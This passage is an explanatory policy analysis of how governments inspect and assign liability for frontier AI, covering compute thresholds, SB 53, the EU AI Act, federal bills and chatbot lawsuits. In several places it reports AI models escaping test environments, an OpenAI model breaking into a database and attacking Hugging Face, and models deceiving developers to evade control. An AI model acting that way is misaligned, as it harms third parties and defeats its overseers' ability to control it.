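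All these checks depend on the developer controlling the computers that hold the model. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can copy the file, and each copy works as well as the original. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Inspectors would have to search private computers all over the world to find the copies, and finding one would not prove wrongdoing, since nearly everybody who downloads a model has a harmless use for it.

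Inspecting how people use an open model is hardly practical, because the developer can neither monitor the copies nor take them back. Users can also modify the model, so inspectors have to judge before release what people might turn it into. After release, inspectors can still monitor the large data centres that run open models for many customers, and guard any scarce materials a particular misuse would require.

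More efficient training would similarly weaken the checks on computing. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 4,400 in three years and 550 in five. If it halves every 14 months, the run would still need about 17,000 in three years. The estimate is several years old. Better chips would further reduce the number needed.

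Some developers can use less computing power by training on the outputs of a rival's model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists this among the ways Chinese companies stayed close to the American frontier, along with smuggled and rented chips. Parekh reports that the US government and the American companies moved in November to block all three.

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Inspectors who watch the biggest sites should therefore still see the most capable new models coming, but they will lose track of older capabilities as smaller owners become able to reproduce them. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, governments have to keep lowering the number of chips that triggers an inspection, and each reduction brings in more harmless sites. Checks on computing can give society a few years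 to prepare for a dangerous capability, but they probably can't contain it permanently.

### What inspectors cost and what they are worth

Inspecting AI is cheap as long as few companies have to be inspected. In 2025 Britain's AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American equivalent was much smaller and got up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. International nuclear inspectors have a larger budget, but they have to cover more than a thousand sites. Epoch AI's analysis of frontier computing, by contrast, concentrates on five developers. Embedded teams are even cheaper. If each of the six METR evaluators cost $500,000 a year, the team would cost $3 million a year.

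The harder limit is the amount of material. After a first automated pass through 481 million transcripts, Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that needed a closer look. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day, 250 days a year, would need about 60 years to review that many. Evaluators therefore have to rely on AI for most of the reading, and if they use the company's own model, they depend on the system they are inspecting. More evaluators would help, but people with the right skills are scarce and AI companies also want to hire them.

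These sums are small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. An inspection programme that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it removed a one in 10,000 annual chance of $1 trillion of harm. Nobody can show that AISI or METR achieves this, for the same reason that nobody can measure how inspections affect the rarest industrial accidents. But waiting for lawsuits would save money only until the first disaster too large for any developer to pay for. An inspector can find a dangerous ability while the model is still on the developer's computers and the developer can still fix it.

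Detecting a problem early helps only if somebody acts on it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) objected to developers' reliance on monitoring because "detection is not prevention." The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger levels, in some cases because competitors might not pause. One of these companies could still release a model after an evaluator there published an alarming report, unless the law gave somebody the power to stop the release.

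## AI laws and bills: which tool legislators have chosen

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, but only the EU's AI Act lets a regulator order a model off the market. The two American laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of the three gives victims a new right to compensation, though a separate EU directive on defective products does. Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, but its three main proposals would all let the government block dangerous models.

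| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Checks before harm | Payment after harm | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in 2024 | Safety plan and yearly outside audit | State can sue for damages | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plan and incident reports | Left to existing law | $1 million per violation |
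| California SB 813 | Never became law | Voluntary private certification | Protection for certified developers | Loss of certification |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety plan and incident reports | Left to existing law | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Regulator can impose fines on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developer must test; regulator can too | Left to existing law | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
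| EU AI Liability Directive | Commission withdrew it in 2025 | None | Negligence, with easier proof | None |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9, 2026 | None | Strict liability for defective products | None beyond compensation |

### California drops the audits

SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced this negligence standard.

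In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop penalties for poor precautions and instead hold developers responsible when carelessness led to a catastrophe. Legislators partly agreed, and the bill's final text let the attorney general seek penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This made the penalties work more like liability than inspection, so they shared liability's weakness in deterring companies that couldn't pay.

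OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy.

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, a year later. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use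 internally. The law doesn't require an outsider to check the plans, reports or summaries.

California's attorney general can fine a developer that breaks its own safety plan, but the fines are small, at most $1 million per violation. A developer that saved $50 million by skipping safety work would have to pay the maximum for 50 violations before the fines equaled its savings. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million, so a one in six chance of the maximum fine would be enough to offset the same $50 million saving. Each California developer also writes its own plan, so it can reduce the risk of a fine by promising less.

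The law also does little about near misses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally define a critical safety incident as one that has caused harm, such as death or injury, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade control. An AI that broke into another company's database, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might not qualify unless it had also deceived OpenAI. A federal draft from June 2026 covered incidents that harmed nobody but left out deception. A law meant to help people learn from near misses would need to cover both kinds of incident.

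New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to make it similar to SB 53. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, and a new office in its financial regulator will oversee developers.

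California is reconsidering mandatory checks. After AI models escaped from test environments in 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under the resulting recommendations, released in November, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing during training and before release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit how far developers let AI design its own successors. These are still only recommendations, but Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety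 Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### Certification in return for legal protection

SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. In the original version, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Certification was voluntary, so this protection was the main reason to seek it.

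The trade resembles Dana's remedy for companies reluctant to test nanomaterials, but Dana would protect a company that found a danger and withdrew its product, whereas SB 813 would have protected developers that kept selling. Suppose a certified model has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm, and a further $2 million safeguard would halve that chance. A developer that has to pay for the harm will buy the safeguard because it saves an expected $5 million, but a developer with complete protection saves nothing by buying it. The standards would therefore have to require every worthwhile precaution.

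Certifiers would also compete for the developers' business, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors competed for polluters' business. Supporters thought the threat of losing a licence would keep certifiers honest. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom backed SB 813, still wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

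In Congress, Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a similar trade in June 2025. Her RISE Act would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they disclosed how they had trained their models and how the models were meant to behave, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Publishing a specification is easier than passing an audit, so the public would have received less in return for giving up its right to sue. Neither bill became law.

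### Europe separates testing from compensation

The EU's AI Act relies on inspection. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, and it can examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require changes or order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by.

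In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that autumn. Recent incidents have revived the debate. Interviewed by Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again.

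The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have until then to write it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when that is likely.

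The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Companies can't claim compensation under it, so a firm whose database an AI broke into would need a different legal claim. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for that product.

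Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a company can't rely on its own failure to look. But if only the developer has the access needed to find a dangerous behaviour, a victim may struggle to show that anyone could have discovered it.

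### Congress and the escaped models

Congress's debate in 2026 began with a dispute over state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have left state common-law remedies in place, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) noted, so victims could still have sued. It would therefore have restricted state inspection more than state liability.

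Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, it would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

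Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and two stronger proposals have appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and what happens afterwards:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
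- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

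SAFE is the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who is sponsoring it with Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. It would also let the regulator limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities, and require human oversight of AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

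Testing before internal use might catch a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, and SAFE's liability rule would also apply to such an attack. Courts could read the rule as strict liability for accidents. It would apply less clearly when a criminal used a model to attack somebody, since the criminal intended the result, but evaluators could still test for the dangerous ability in advance. Using testing and liability together is close to the combination that works best in Shavell's model.

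SAFE's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. At the rate of efficiency gains Epoch AI estimated, a developer could by then match today's models with about a fifth of the computing power. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay SAFE's biggest problem.

None of the three proposals is law. SAFE is a discussion draft that its sponsors released on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

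Other members of Congress want to rely on liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

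The AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill, shows how much the liability standard matters. According to the text at congress.wiki, a person suing over a defective design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If nobody knows how to stop a model from deceiving people, there may be no such alternative. The bill makes an exception when the product's design is "manifestly unreasonable".

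### Families sue chatbot makers

Courts have been handling AI harms under existing law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the chatbots. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product.

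Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other developers therefore learned little about what a similar failure would cost them.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, some over deaths and others over psychological harm.

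Both companies changed their products after families sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the companies, so nobody can tell how much the lawsuits contributed. These cases suit liability unusually well because the families know which company made the chatbot, the conversations are on record, and companies as large as OpenAI and Google can pay damages. Proving that the chatbot caused a death is still difficult.

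California legislators have passed two laws that help people who sue over chatbots. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to take precautions against the chatbots encouraging suicide, and lets people injured by a violation sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. AB 316, also new, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. Neither law makes a careful company liable for harm it couldn't have prevented.

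Lawsuits over escaped models are less predictable. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts should apply strict liability, as they do to blasting, because developers can't remove all the danger that advanced AI poses to computer systems. Porcaro cites reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own model had attacked Hugging Face. If a developer can miss its own model's attack for that long, a victim with less information may never find out whom to sue.

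### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can investigate a company before anyone sues it. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their companion chatbots. In the summer of 2026 it began investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI had broken consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed documents about their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

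The FTC is relying on an old law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The subpoenas work like an inspection because they let officials examine records that a developer has never published, but the agency isn't testing models and has no power to license them. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this law, but it can order the company to change its behaviour, then seek penalties if the company disobeys.

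A deception case depends largely on what a company has told the public. The FTC has an obvious case against a developer that promises to test every model and doesn't, but a weaker one against a developer that promised nothing. Like SB 53, the investigation could therefore make companies keep their promises while discouraging them from making new ones.

### The administration's preference for existing law

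The Trump administration has spoken in favour of liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might not be strong enough. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and a customer who gave the model its instructions.

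The administration has also used inspection. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October to report incidents immediately, and Hashim and colleagues say the task force has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also say MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. An executive policy can take effect sooner than a law, but a president can drop it without Congress's approval.

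### Industry, safety advocates and smaller firms

AI companies have long said that they want some federal oversight. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models. The disagreement is mostly over how much power officials should have. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger also had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a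 model that had escaped its developer's control.

Anthropic called these policies sensible. A high threshold protects developers from officials who might block a model for political reasons or out of excessive caution. But officials would have to act before the harm, when the evidence is weakest, and they may be unable to prove that a danger is imminent until it is too late. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after other safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the draft.

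The draft would also have let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition would have ruled out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still have hired a more lenient evaluator next time, which was the problem with Gujarat's auditors.

Safety advocates generally want both inspection and liability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for federal rules, argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket legal protection, would attach consequences to the other obligations. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. SAFE follows this advice more closely than the other bills.

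Other critics fear that strict rules would entrench the largest companies. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to get regulations that would favour it over smaller rivals. The concern has a basis, because much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on a company's size. A $2 million audit would take 4% of a firm's annual revenue if it earned $50 million, but 0.02% if it earned $10 billion. A licensing system like MONITOR's could also add months of waiting, which would be hardest on start-ups with little cash.

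Legislators have exempted smaller firms. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and the Great American AI Act draft applied only to those above $50 million. This protects competition, but firms with little revenue often can't pay the damages a court would award. The exemptions have mattered little while frontier training has cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they will matter more as smaller firms become able to train dangerous models. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, provided the government paid for small firms' tests.

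### What each tool costs politically

Disclosure requirements have been the easiest to pass. Companies already publish safety plans, the state needs few staff to receive them, and nobody has to decide whether a model is safe enough. Both American governors who signed frontier AI laws had first resisted stronger versions. CSIS finds an emerging consensus on published safety plans in state and international rules, but these rules are also the least demanding for developers.

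Politicians can praise existing liability law even more easily, because courts apply it and no legislator has to vote for anything. Changing the law is harder. The lawsuits SB 1047 would have allowed helped to unite the largest technology companies against it, and the EU abandoned a liability directive written specifically for AI. The EU's new product liability directive covers everything from software to kitchen appliances, so AI developers were only one of many industries affected. California has let people sue over companion chatbots, whose victims include identifiable children with grieving parents, whereas there are no victims to testify at a hearing about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

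Trahan has put inspection in one bill and liability in another. This may just reflect how Congress divides its work, but it also lets members who dislike lawsuits vote for the inspection bill. SAFE combines the two tools, and its progress will show whether they can pass together. It could lose industry support because of its liability rule, and also because it doesn't override state laws. Obernolte co-wrote the FRONTIER Act when it still overrode some state laws, but he isn't formally a sponsor of the revised version.

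Mandatory inspection became much more popular because of public incidents, none of them catastrophic, in which AI models broke into other people's computers. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required yearly audits, but in 2026 he was recommending independent tests and emergency shutdowns.

An inspection law also needs political support after it passes, because legislators have to fund the inspectors every year. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as the capacity of the federal agency responsible. A legislature can take credit for the requirement and then underfund the agency, which would weaken the law without a vote to repeal it.
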